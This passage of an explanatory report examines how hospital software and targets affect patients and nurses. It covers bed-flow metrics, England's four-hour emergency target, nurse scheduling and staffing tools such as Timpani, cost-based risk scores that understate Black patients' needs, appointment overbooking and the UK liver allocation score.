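The spillover estimate is the less certain of the two. Off-service placement is most common when a hospital is full, and full hospitals are slow for many reasons. Lim and colleagues use statistical corrections to separate these effects, but those depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

*Quality of care and outcomes in internal medicine patients* (Bogler, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study of 22,519 patients at two Toronto hospitals, found that off-service patients generally did better than the others. They stayed 4.1 days, compared with 6.2, and were less likely to die in the hospital (2.6% against 3.3%). They also had a third as many recorded mishaps, such as falls. Readmissions were about the same.

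The researchers suspect that staff sent the simpler cases to other wards. The way the researchers grouped patients may have added to the difference, because they counted anyone who started on the wrong ward and later moved to the right one as having been on the right ward. Patients who stayed longer had more chance to move, so long stays would tend to end up in that group. Bogler and colleagues also cite two studies that found higher mortality among off-service patients. The safest reading is that placement on another ward lengthens stays, while its effect on deaths depends heavily on which patients go there.

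### A bed in the corridor

Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem used to keep patients in the emergency department until a ward had a free bed in a room. In early 2016 it began moving stable patients to the wards in the morning, some to corridor beds, where most waited only until the end of the day. Each ward had 40 regular beds and took four to seven extra patients without extra staff.

*The association between hallway boarding in internal wards, readmission and mortality rates* (Ben Shoham and Munter, 2021) compared 8,583 admissions before the change with 11,962 after it. The study included everyone on two wards, whether in a room or a corridor, so it would also detect harm to patients who were already there. In-hospital deaths fell from 17.5% to 13.2% of admissions. After adjustment for age, illness and trends over time, the odds of death were 24% lower. Deaths in the month after discharge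 showed no clear change.

The number of deaths fell along with the death rate, from roughly 41 a month to 36, even though admissions rose by 17%. This makes it less likely that the rate fell simply because the ward took in healthier people. Patients may have benefited from getting to the ward sooner, but deaths were already declining before 2016, and a before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't fully separate that benefit from the existing trend.

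The odds of readmission, however, rose by 18%, with a confidence interval that just includes no change. On an average day, the same nurses and doctors on each ward cared for five or six more patients. An Israeli government committee later recommended banning corridor beds because they violate patients' privacy and dignity, which mortality figures don't measure. But earlier studies cited by Ben Shoham and Munter found that patients would rather board in a ward corridor than in the emergency department.

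### Home too soon

Sending patients home earlier is the most tempting way to make room. In *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality*, Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani (2022) express occupancy, the share of beds in use, as average length of stay times daily discharges, divided by the number of beds. With 100 beds, 30 discharges a day and an average stay of three days, occupancy is 90%. Cutting the average stay by a tenth lowers occupancy to 81% and frees nine beds.

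Some patients may then come back. If each readmission lasts three days, three extra readmissions a day would fill the nine beds again. With fewer, the hospital still gains beds, so a program that counts only beds would record a gain even if two of every 30 patients it helped send home came back ill.

Direct evidence that discharge software causes this is lacking, and studies of crowded hospitals give mixed results. Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani analysed English public hospitals from 2010/11 to 2017/18. Where occupancy was 5 percentage points higher, mortality was, in relative terms, 1.1% higher overall and 3.1% higher after surgery, but emergency readmissions were no more common. These links mostly reflect lasting differences between hospitals, so crowding may not be the cause. Another English study, which they cite, found a small increase in readmissions after accounting for these differences.

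On one of the two Jerusalem wards, stays became 0.7 days shorter and readmissions didn't clearly change. On the other, stays were as long as before, but the odds of readmission rose by 44%. Ben Shoham and Munter suggest that patients on the second ward got less care per day because staff had more people to look after. If so, a hospital could send patients home before they were fully treated without shortening their stays, and a check on early discharges alone would miss it.

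Readmission figures can also miss harm. The Jerusalem and Toronto researchers could count only patients who returned to their own hospitals, so their readmission figures left out anyone who went to another hospital or died at home.

### Out of intensive care

When intensive care is full and another patient needs a bed, staff may move out the patient who seems least ill. Suppose staff in the invented hospital do this to make room for Mr Chen, the ward patient who set off the alert. The patient they move out takes the free bed on Dana's ward, Mr Chen goes up to intensive care, and cleaners prepare his old bed for one of the two people boarding downstairs.

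A bed tool would record no loss, because one bed is free both before and after the exchange. But the patient who moved has gone from a unit with at most two patients per nurse to a ward with up to five. Dana no longer has 30 minutes of work to do for Mr Chen, but has 40 minutes to do for a new arrival who was in intensive care that morning. If that patient gets worse and has to return to intensive care, somebody else must move.

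No one knows how often this happens because of bed software. Neither Bradford's safety analysis nor Sutter's published figures separate out these patients. Kohn and colleagues found a slight rise in deaths in strained intensive care units, but that figure is an average and could hide a larger risk to the few who left early. Hospitals already record when patients enter and leave intensive care, so they could count returns within two or three days and check whether these follow days when the unit was full.

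### England's four-hour target

England has already tried managing hospitals by a single measure of emergency care. From 2004, emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010. By 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Computer systems tracked how long each patient had been in the department and warned staff as the limit approached. One medical student said a patient's name "lights up like a Christmas tree" after three hours.

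Bevan and Hood (2006) report that the official share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In 2004/05, 96% of patients officially got through within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Some may have misremembered, but a 19-point gap is hard to explain by faulty memory alone.

Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of how hospitals gamed the target. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies. Some cancelled planned operations or brought in extra staff while the government was measuring. To meet a separate target of giving patients a bed within 12 hours, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Nobody audited this systematically, so it is unclear how common the gaming was.

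Yet the four-hour target probably saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the large spike in departures just before four hours to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. They then compared patients' actual outcomes with those they would expect from these waits. Affected patients left 21 minutes sooner on average, and 14% fewer of them died within 30 days. After a year the reduction was 3%, mostly because many more people in both groups had died by then.

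Doctors also admitted more patients, often apparently just to meet the waiting-time target, since these patients received little extra treatment on the wards. Gruber and colleagues checked whether admission or speed explained the fall in deaths. Deaths fell more in the groups of patients whose waits shortened most, but they didn't fall more at times when the target caused more admissions, so speed is the likelier cause. A later study of over 5 million patients also suggests that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival.

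The method assumes that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours, and that the patients staff hurried were otherwise similar to those they didn't hurry. Several checks support both assumptions. One check also showed that when many patients were close to the four-hour target, newcomers with similarly slow cases waited longer, because doctors had turned to the patients about to breach it.

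The estimate also leaves out anyone who wasn't in the department's records during those hours, such as a person waiting for a delayed ambulance or someone at home whose operation the hospital had cancelled. The lives saved and the gaming are both credible, but nobody has calculated their combined effect. By the mid-2010s, hospitals still couldn't keep up with demand. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, they had missed the 95% target nationally since July 2015.

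### Measures to read together

A hospital that gives bed software an objective can expect the same mixture of real improvement and hidden drawbacks. For each figure the software is likely to improve, the hospital needs to track at least one other that measures where the pressure would probably move.

| If this improves | Also check | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the emergency department | Time in ambulances outside, number of patients in corridors | Patients may be waiting where nobody starts a clock |
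| Number of patients boarding | Patients per nurse on the wards, share of patients off service | The wards may have absorbed them |
| Length of hospital stay | Readmissions to any hospital, deaths after discharge | Patients may have left too soon |
| Free intensive care beds | Returns to intensive care | Patients may have moved out too soon |
| Any of the above | Cancelled operations and follow-up appointments | People at home may have made the room |

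The figures should cover the same weeks and, where possible, track the same patients between departments. A patient might leave the emergency department in three hours, spend the night in a ward corridor, go home a day early and return the following week. The emergency department would record a short wait, the ward would record a short stay, and the return would look like a new arrival.

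## What happens to nurses and patients when software sets shifts and staffing?

A hospital that moves patients to its wards faster also needs nurses there. Managers usually decide weeks ahead who will be on duty, now with help from two kinds of software. Scheduling software assigns individual nurses to shifts, and staffing software estimates how many nurses each unit needs.

### A schedule as thousands of yes-or-no answers

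Scheduling software assigns shifts by solving an optimisation problem with one variable for every combination of nurse, day and shift. The variable x(i, d, s) is 1 if nurse i works shift s on day d, and 0 if not. A schedule for 156 nurses over 30 days, with three shifts a day, has 14,040 variables.

Every schedule must obey certain hard rules. A system in Taiwan, which Wang (2026) describes in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, has five:

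- Each shift has enough nurses, so the sum of x(i, d, s) over all nurses is at least the number required.
- Nobody works more than one shift a day.
- Nobody works more than five shifts in any six days.
- Nobody works a day shift straight after a night shift, so x(i, d, night) + x(i, d+1, day) ≤ 1.
- Each shift has enough nurses with the right skills.

Many schedules may meet the rules, so the program chooses among them by adding up penalties for undesirable outcomes, such as refusing a request for a day off or giving one nurse most of the weekends.

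Suppose three nurses, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have to cover three nights over a long weekend, one nurse per night. Each has told the software how much they mind working a night, and their answers become penalties of 3 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 5 for Chloe.

| Objective | Ana's nights | Ben's nights | Chloe's nights | Total penalty | Worst individual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total penalty | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
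| Smallest worst individual penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 |

With the first objective, Ana works the whole weekend because she minds each night a little less than the others do. For the second, the program adds a variable z, requires each nurse's penalty to be no more than z, and makes z as small as possible. Each nurse then works one night, which raises the total penalty but keeps each nurse's penalty at 5 or below.

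Minimising the total also rewards exaggeration. If Ana had claimed that a night was worth 6, Ben would have got all three.

Another way to spread the load is to make penalties rise with each extra shift. If a second night in a row counts double and a third counts triple, giving Ana all three nights adds up to a penalty of 3 + 6 + 9 = 18. Giving each nurse one night then has the lowest total, 12, so even a program that only minimises the total will choose it. The Taiwanese system uses rising penalties for fatigue and also penalises differences between nurses in their hours, weekends and nights.

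### Six months in Taiwan

Wang's study took place at a 671-bed teaching hospital in New Taipei City. Managers in eight departments made schedules by hand from January to June 2023 and with the software from July to December. Of the 156 nurses, 42 were novices with less than three years' experience.

The software first estimates how much work each nurse can take on from factors such as recent overtime and years of experience. An optimiser then builds the month's schedule in about 13 minutes. Four nurse managers and two informatics specialists agreed on the weights: 30% for even workloads, 25% for preferences, 20% for the mix of experience on each shift, 15% for labour rules and 10% for avoiding too few or too many staff.

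Shapley values like those in TriageGO can show a nurse which inputs most affected the estimate of how much work she can take on. They don't explain her shift assignment, which the optimiser makes. A nurse could learn that her fatigue score was low without learning why she got the Saturday night shift and a colleague with the same score didn't.

For the fairness audit, the hospital divided each group's share of unpopular shifts by its share of the staff, and treated a ratio from 0.80 to 1.20 as acceptable. Novices made up 26.9% of the nurses but worked 42.1% of the night shifts, a ratio of 1.56. A committee of 13, including one elected nurse representative and eight nursing managers, reviewed any warnings each month.

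| Measure | By hand | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' time per monthly schedule | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| Schedule error rate | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Spread of workload (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Preferences met | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Nurses' satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Novices' share of night shifts | 42.1% | 27.4% |

For nurses who average 20 shifts a month, the standard deviation would have fallen from 3.6 shifts to 1.8.

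Wang describes the result as "leveling up", because nurses at every level of experience got more of what they asked for. But night shifts have to be covered, so giving novices fewer means giving other nurses more. When novices' share falls from 42% to 27%, everyone else's rises from 58% to 73%, so the more experienced nurses work about a quarter more nights if the total stays the same. Moving night work from novices to them is probably fairer, and it may help patients by putting more experience on the wards at night.

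The hospital also re-ran its schedules on a computer with different weights. More weight on even workloads cut the spread to 0.07, but the share of preferences met fell from 84.6% to 79.3%. More weight on preferences raised that share to 89.1% and the spread to 0.12. Novices' share of unpopular shifts stayed close to their share of the staff in all seven versions. Wang calls this a structural guarantee against bias, which is too strong a claim to base on seven sets of weights at one hospital.

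Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent or implausible. It reports 164 night shifts in the first six months, but eight departments with only one nurse each at night would need more than 1,400. Novices have exactly 69 shifts in each of the four unpopular categories before the change and 49 in each afterwards. The share of preferences met with the standard weights is 88.1% in one table and 84.6% in another. The optimiser guarantees that its schedules obey the rest rule, yet the average schedule broke it 0.7 times, perhaps because people changed the schedules afterwards.

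The saving in managers' time is the most believable result, because solvers are good at searching through combinations. The evidence on fairness should be checked against the raw data, which aren't public. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so anything else that changed in mid-2023 could also have affected satisfaction. Wang didn't measure patient outcomes such as falls or medication errors.

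### What nurses count as fair

Nurses want more from a schedule than an even spread of shifts. Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, held focus groups with 21 nurses, supervisors and temporary staff in Switzerland. Eighteen stressed fairness and participation, meaning they wanted to see how the schedule was made and have a say in it. Sixteen wanted flexibility, such as being able to swap shifts or choose their own.

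Thirteen participants thought AI could make scheduling fairer or more efficient, while eight worried about its reliability and the loss of human oversight. The participants were volunteers from hospitals, nursing homes and home care, so these proportions are weak evidence about nurses in general. But the distinction they drew matters for design, because nurses may accept one schedule and resent another with identical penalties, depending on how managers arrived at each.

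Wang's team found something similar in its interviews with nurses in Taiwan. Most said that explanations helped settle disputes, but 11 of 24 were still unhappy when the rules on evenness overrode something they badly wanted. About half of the 156 nurses regularly looked at the explanations, but nobody tested whether the nurses understood them.

### How many nurses does a ward need?

A scheduling program takes the number of nurses per shift as given. In acuity-based staffing, other software calculates that number from each patient's acuity, which here means their need for nursing care rather than their urgency grade at triage. The software estimates the hours of nursing each patient will need, adds them up for the ward, and divides by the length of a shift.

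On a ward with 20 patients and 12-hour shifts, the software might estimate that each patient needs 2.4 hours of nursing per shift, a total of 48 hours, or four nurses. If each patient actually needs 3 hours, the total is 60 hours and the ward needs five nurses, so an error of 36 minutes per patient leaves it one nurse short. The four nurses on duty each have 15 hours of work to do in 12 hours, a traffic intensity of 1.25, so some of the work will not get done. As on other overstretched wards, the nurses would probably cut comfort care first.

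A legal cap on patients per nurse might not prevent this, since four nurses for 20 patients is exactly California's limit for a general ward. The state also requires hospitals to adjust staffing for acuity, as Becker's Hospital Review's *California HCA hospital violating staffing law* explains, but that protects patients only if the acuity estimate is right. In the case the article covers, the union at Good Samaritan Hospital in San Jose accused managers of ignoring acuity, after nurses had filed more than 100 forms about unsafe staffing and missed breaks.

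Overestimates of staffing need are also easier to spot than underestimates. A manager will notice an extra nurse on the payroll, but a ward left short of nurses by an underestimate still appears fully staffed in the records.

Research on nurse staffing suggests that software that sets staffing levels could affect patient deaths and nurse burnout. Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, compared 168 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days, and with 23% higher odds of burnout among nurses. Hospitals with fewer nurses per patient may be worse in other ways, so staffing may not explain the whole difference.

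Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011) avoided much of that problem in *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* by comparing patients within one large hospital, across nearly 200,000 admissions. A patient's risk of death rose by 2% for each shift on which the unit was at least eight nursing hours below its target, and by 4% for each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges. Hospitals that use bed software to speed up turnover could therefore be putting patients at greater risk.

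The targets in that study came from a system that classified patients by their need for care, so it is in effect a study of acuity-based staffing. Missing the target was dangerous because the target reflected how much care patients needed. If the system had underestimated that need, many of the dangerous shifts would have counted as fully staffed, with no less risk to patients.

The best evidence that more nurses cause fewer deaths is from Queensland, Australia, which set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios at 27 public hospitals in 2016. In *Effects of Nurse-to-Patient Ratio Legislation on Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Readmissions, and Length of Stay*, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) found that the odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% at those hospitals but did not change significantly at 28 others. The government chose the hospitals rather than assigning them at random, but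 staffing levels set by law are less likely than those set by managers to reflect how well a hospital was already doing.

### Timpani

Timpani is the most disputed scheduling software in the US. HCA Healthcare, the country's largest hospital company, developed it with the data company Palantir. Timpani forecasts how many staff a unit will need and builds schedules based on expected demand and nurses' skills and preferences, according to the American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish, reports that more than 130 HCA hospitals use it.

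HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) says that the scheduling software Timpani runs through millions of scenarios to find the best schedule for a unit and gives each shift a suitable mix of experience. The company says the software has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours and that nurses who asked for a day off got it 98% of the time.

Wells and Park gave a very different picture in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They call AI a marketing term, reject the idea of a nursing shortage, and argue that a tool's effects on power and working life matter as much as its technical performance. The report opens with a fictional nurse, put together from real nurses' experiences. She had asked for a shift off but works it anyway because she can't find anyone able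 to override the software.

The evidence comes from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, all members of National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union. Nurses described working six shifts in a row, having requests for time off ignored, and an intensive care shift with far too few staff, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the report. Wells and Park acknowledge that such a small sample can't show how common these problems are. HCA replied that the software can't be judged by the opinions of 16 union members, and repeated that it saves managers a lot of time.

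Both accounts could be true. HCA said in the same article that about 7,000 staff used Timpani daily. If each asked for two days off a month, a 98% success rate would mean 280 refusals a month, and the union could easily find nurses who had been refused. The refusals might also fall on the same few people every month, like Ana's weekend nights, and an average wouldn't show that. HCA gives no figure for the old way of scheduling, so it's unclear whether 98% is an improvement.

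The six shifts in a row are more informative. The Taiwanese hospital's rule, an easy one to write, allows at most five shifts in any six days and would have prevented such a schedule. If the nurses' account is accurate, either Timpani lacked that rule at their hospital or someone could override it. HCA could resolve much of the dispute by publishing its hard rules, how refused requests were distributed, and how many shifts fell short of their required staffing.

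### Who can overrule the number?

Nurses' unions object most strongly to losing the power to say that a ward needs more staff. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) says that Timpani moves staffing decisions from managers at each hospital to a central office in Nashville. But HCA says that local leaders check the schedules, and one of its executives told the American Hospital Association that AI should enhance human decisions, not replace them. Even if local managers can swap nurses on a schedule, they might well have no power to add more.

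In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I’m a neurology ICU nurse. The creep of AI in our hospitals terrifies me*, an intensive care nurse says that nurses used to point to a patient's score to argue that the patient needed a nurse to themselves. After the hospital brought in new software, the scores ran from "one to infinity" and nobody understood them, so nurses could no longer use them to make that argument.

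Nurses at another hospital won back the final say over Clairvia, a program that rates patients' acuity. They were preparing to picket when managers issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about hours of care. National Nurses United advises nurses to use the memo by telling managers when a patient needs more care than the software's rating suggests. But the memo doesn't add staff, so if a ward has only four nurses and one patient gets a nurse to themselves, three are left for everyone else.

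The two sides also disagree about the cause of the problem. In the American Medical Association's article, HCA says "the answer is not simply adding staff". The union wants more nurses hired and accuses HCA of using AI to justify cuts. In *Risky Business*, National Nurses United says 1.3 million licensed nurses have stopped working because hospitals are unsafe. Better scheduling can help either way, because it reduces the number of shifts with too many or too few nurses. But if the total number of hours is too low, the software can only change which shifts are short of nurses.

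Employers say they already involve staff. According to Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic help shape AI tools and spending on them. The California Nurses Association wants workers to have a veto, not just consultation. It demands that they be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed", as quoted in 404 Media's *nurses protest AI automation*.

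Nurses' contracts are starting to cover AI, and one is already in dispute. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reported in July that the New York State Nurses Association blamed AI for layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. The union says the layoffs broke protections that nurses won in a strike earlier in the year. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) explains that the hospital replaced the nurses through a contract with Datavant, a company that makes heavy use of AI. The outcome may show whether such protections also apply when a hospital hires an outside company that uses AI.

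### Nurses by app

Some hospitals and nursing homes fill gaps in their schedules through apps such as ShiftKey and Clipboard Health, which offer single shifts to nurses who work as contractors. On some apps, nurses bid for shifts. The AI Now Institute's *nurses sound alarm as uber for nursing apps push to deregulate healthcare* (2026) reports that the ten best-known platforms have about $1.4 billion in funding and are lobbying states to loosen staffing rules.

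Wells, who also worked on the Timpani report, worries more that apps will make jobs worse than that they will eliminate them. The companies didn't respond when Proof News asked them for comment for *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*. A nurse hired through an app is usually better than an unfilled shift. But a scheduling program that counts every nurse as 1 will count the shift as fully covered, even if the new nurse has never seen the ward and the regular nurses have to spend part of the shift showing them where things are.

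### When fairness to nurses leaves patients short

Fairness among nurses concerns who works the nights, weekends and hardest shifts, while fairness among patients concerns whether each gets care in line with their need. The two often go together, since exhausted nurses are bad for both groups, but a schedule can achieve one without the other.

A small unit might have six nurses, two of whom can look after a patient on a breathing machine. It needs two nurses each night, at least one with that skill. Over 30 nights that makes 60 shifts, or 10 per nurse if they are shared equally.

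| Schedule | Nights for each skilled nurse | Nights for each other nurse | Nights without a skilled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal nights | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A skilled nurse every night | 15 | 7.5 on average | 0 |
| A third nurse learns the skill | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The first schedule would pass an audit of how evenly nurses share night shifts, but on 10 nights a patient on a breathing machine would have nobody qualified to help. The second schedule protects patients by giving two nurses twice as many nights as their colleagues. An audit that compares nurses by experience, like the Taiwanese one, could flag this schedule as biased against skilled staff.

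Most hospitals would rightly make the skill a hard requirement, as the Taiwanese hospital did, and accept an uneven split of night shifts. They could pay the two nurses extra or give them first choice of holidays. Training a third nurse would remove the conflict, but a scheduling program can't produce that solution because it treats each nurse's skills as fixed.

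## How can a wrong measure of need push patients down the list?

Hospital records don't contain a direct measure of need. Developers of software that ranks patients therefore have to pick a proxy that the records do contain, such as cost or past admissions, and train a model to predict it. They call this proxy the model's label. If the label differs from need, even a model that predicts it perfectly can put patients in the wrong order.

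### Same illness, different bills

Mrs Hall and Mrs Reed, two invented patients, have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. A programme that offers extra nursing support has one place left. Mrs Hall lives near a specialist clinic and goes often, so her care costs $9,000 a year. Mrs Reed can't easily leave work for appointments, so her care costs $7,200. A model that ranks patients by predicted cost correctly predicts that each woman's costs will stay the same next year, and it ranks Mrs Hall first.

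Mrs Reed would need a fifth condition to rank equally with the other patient. A more accurate model wouldn't help her, because the prediction is already right. Choosing between the two at random would be fairer.

### Cost in place of need

Many US hospitals and insurers use commercial models to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used models, with data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the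 55th.

The model used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs. It did not use race. To check for bias, the researchers asked whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome, whatever their race. If R is the score and Y the outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

The model's scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 the following year, and care for White patients cost $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

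Using cost to measure need pushed Black patients down the list because their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other possible barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare, mistrust and doctors' biases.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimates that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This probably overstates the effect of a fair ranking, because the simulation swaps healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it but never brings in sick White patients from below. The paper's models retrained with different labels are a better guide. The table covers the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

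| Label | Black patients in this group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained on illness selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the one trained on total costs. The patients it selects account for more of the illness but less of the spending. Even a hospital that mainly wants to save money, and so might prefer the model trained on costs, might do better with the one trained on illness, because these programmes work mostly by preventing crises.

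The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to use an improved label in a later version of the product. It is unclear whether hospitals received it, or whether more of the sickest patients got help as a result.

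### Who shares the double-booked slot?

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some use software to book two patients into the same slot. Suppose a clinic has three 20-minute slots for four patients. Two have a 90% chance of coming and the other two a 60% chance. The last slot of the morning has to take two people, and if both come, one waits 20 minutes.

| Patients who share the slot | Chance that both come | Average total wait |
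|---|---|---|
| Both 60% patients | 36% | 7.2 minutes |
| One of each | 54% | 10.8 minutes |
| Both 90% patients | 81% | 16.2 minutes |

Software that minimises total waiting always pairs the two 60% patients. If staff choose at random whom to see first, each of these patients waits 6 minutes on average when they come, while the other two never wait. This unfairness can arise even when the predictions are exactly right, because the objective counts minutes of waiting without considering who waits.

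*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) examines how appointment overbooking affects Black patients. Scheduling software usually tries to minimize a combination of patients' waiting time and the clinician's idle time and overtime, according to Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*. If the patients most likely to miss appointments mostly belong to one demographic group, that group gets a disproportionate share of the overbooked slots. *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, says that Black patients can wait 30% longer than others. That figure comes from research on healthcare waits in general, so overbooking software may explain only part of it.

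The researchers made the software minimise racial disparity in waiting as well. In the four-patient example, sharing the burden by pairing one patient of each kind raises the average total wait by half. But *Overbooked and Overlooked* reports that, in tests on simulated and real data, the change eliminated the disparity with no significant increase in scheduling cost. Larger clinics have more possible schedules, so they can probably find fairer ones that are almost as efficient.

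These were computer tests, and the method still needs a trial in a working clinic. It isn't known how many of the hospitals that use AI for scheduling double-book patients this way. A clinic could also use the same predictions to decide which patients to phone or offer transport, which might get more of them to their appointments without making anyone wait.

### A liver and a five-year limit

In March 2018, the UK began using a score to decide which patient is offered a donated liver first, for many of the livers donated. The Transplant Benefit Score is the patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, counts survival only over the next five years. Its policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), explains that the group behind the scheme wanted a system with the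 fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the time a patient joined it.

The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients. In this invented example, neither would live five years without a transplant. All figures are in years.

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one, counting only five years | Score | Survival with one, over a lifetime | Lifetime gain |
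|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65-year-old | 0.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 12 | 11.3 |
| 30-year-old | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 30 | 27.5 |

The UK's liver matching algorithm can rank a 65-year-old above a 30-year-old who would gain more than twice as many years from a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the algorithm counts survival only over five years, so expected survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon someone would die without one. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data weren't readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015 that this would underestimate the benefit to younger people.

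Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60. By 2023 the gap was 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The gap had almost quadrupled, which is probably what the headline refers to.

A longer wait may be the right choice for some patients. Olive McGowan, the authority's chief nurse, told the BBC that the priority must be to prevent deaths on the waiting list. A patient who can survive another two years may get a later liver, while one with eight months left may not. But transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton said that younger patients get sicker while they wait, which lowers their chances of a successful transplant, and that some die. The five-year limit is defensible if the aim is to prevent deaths in the near future, but it is a poor choice if the aim is to save as many years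 of life as possible. Scores used to allocate ventilators in a crisis can raise the same question of how far ahead to look.

One liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. That was too strong, since according to the authority, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. But we can't tell whether 133 was a fair share without knowing how many young people were waiting.

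One of the other routes uses livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which transplant centres can give to any of their patients. These livers have about twice the usual risk of failure. Young patients may be getting riskier organs if they depend on this route more than older patients do. PSC Support is a charity for people with a liver disease often diagnosed in young adulthood. Its statement *NLOS* still calls this route a lifeline because doctors can use it to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

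The score's effect on deaths is less clear than it first appeared. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, without worse survival after transplants. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers a longer period, shows that between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Before the scheme, the figure was 10% to 11%. The pandemic disrupted some of the years under the scheme.

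The score also wrongly predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers built the two models with data from different groups of people. Patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. The authority updated the calculation in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

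In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked for changes that included giving more weight to years of life gained after the first five (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). PSC Support later said the draft report of an official review recommended a score based on need, which could include quality of life. The draft also recommended an appeals process, a tool for calculating scores, and no longer using age without adjustment. In December, Manas (2025), the authority's medical director for transplantation, announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would be implemented, but he gave no date for a new score. PSC Support worried about delays because some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

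Any new score will also move some patients down the list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group". For example, if older patients do die sooner than younger ones with equally severe liver disease, a score that ignores age could lead to more older patients dying before they get a liver.

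### What the records leave out

Even with the right label, a model can underestimate the needs of people whose records are incomplete because they have had less access to care. Suppose heart failure raises a patient's risk of a crisis from 5% to 20%, and software flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. If doctors in a poor district have diagnosed only half the people with heart failure, the software will miss the other half.

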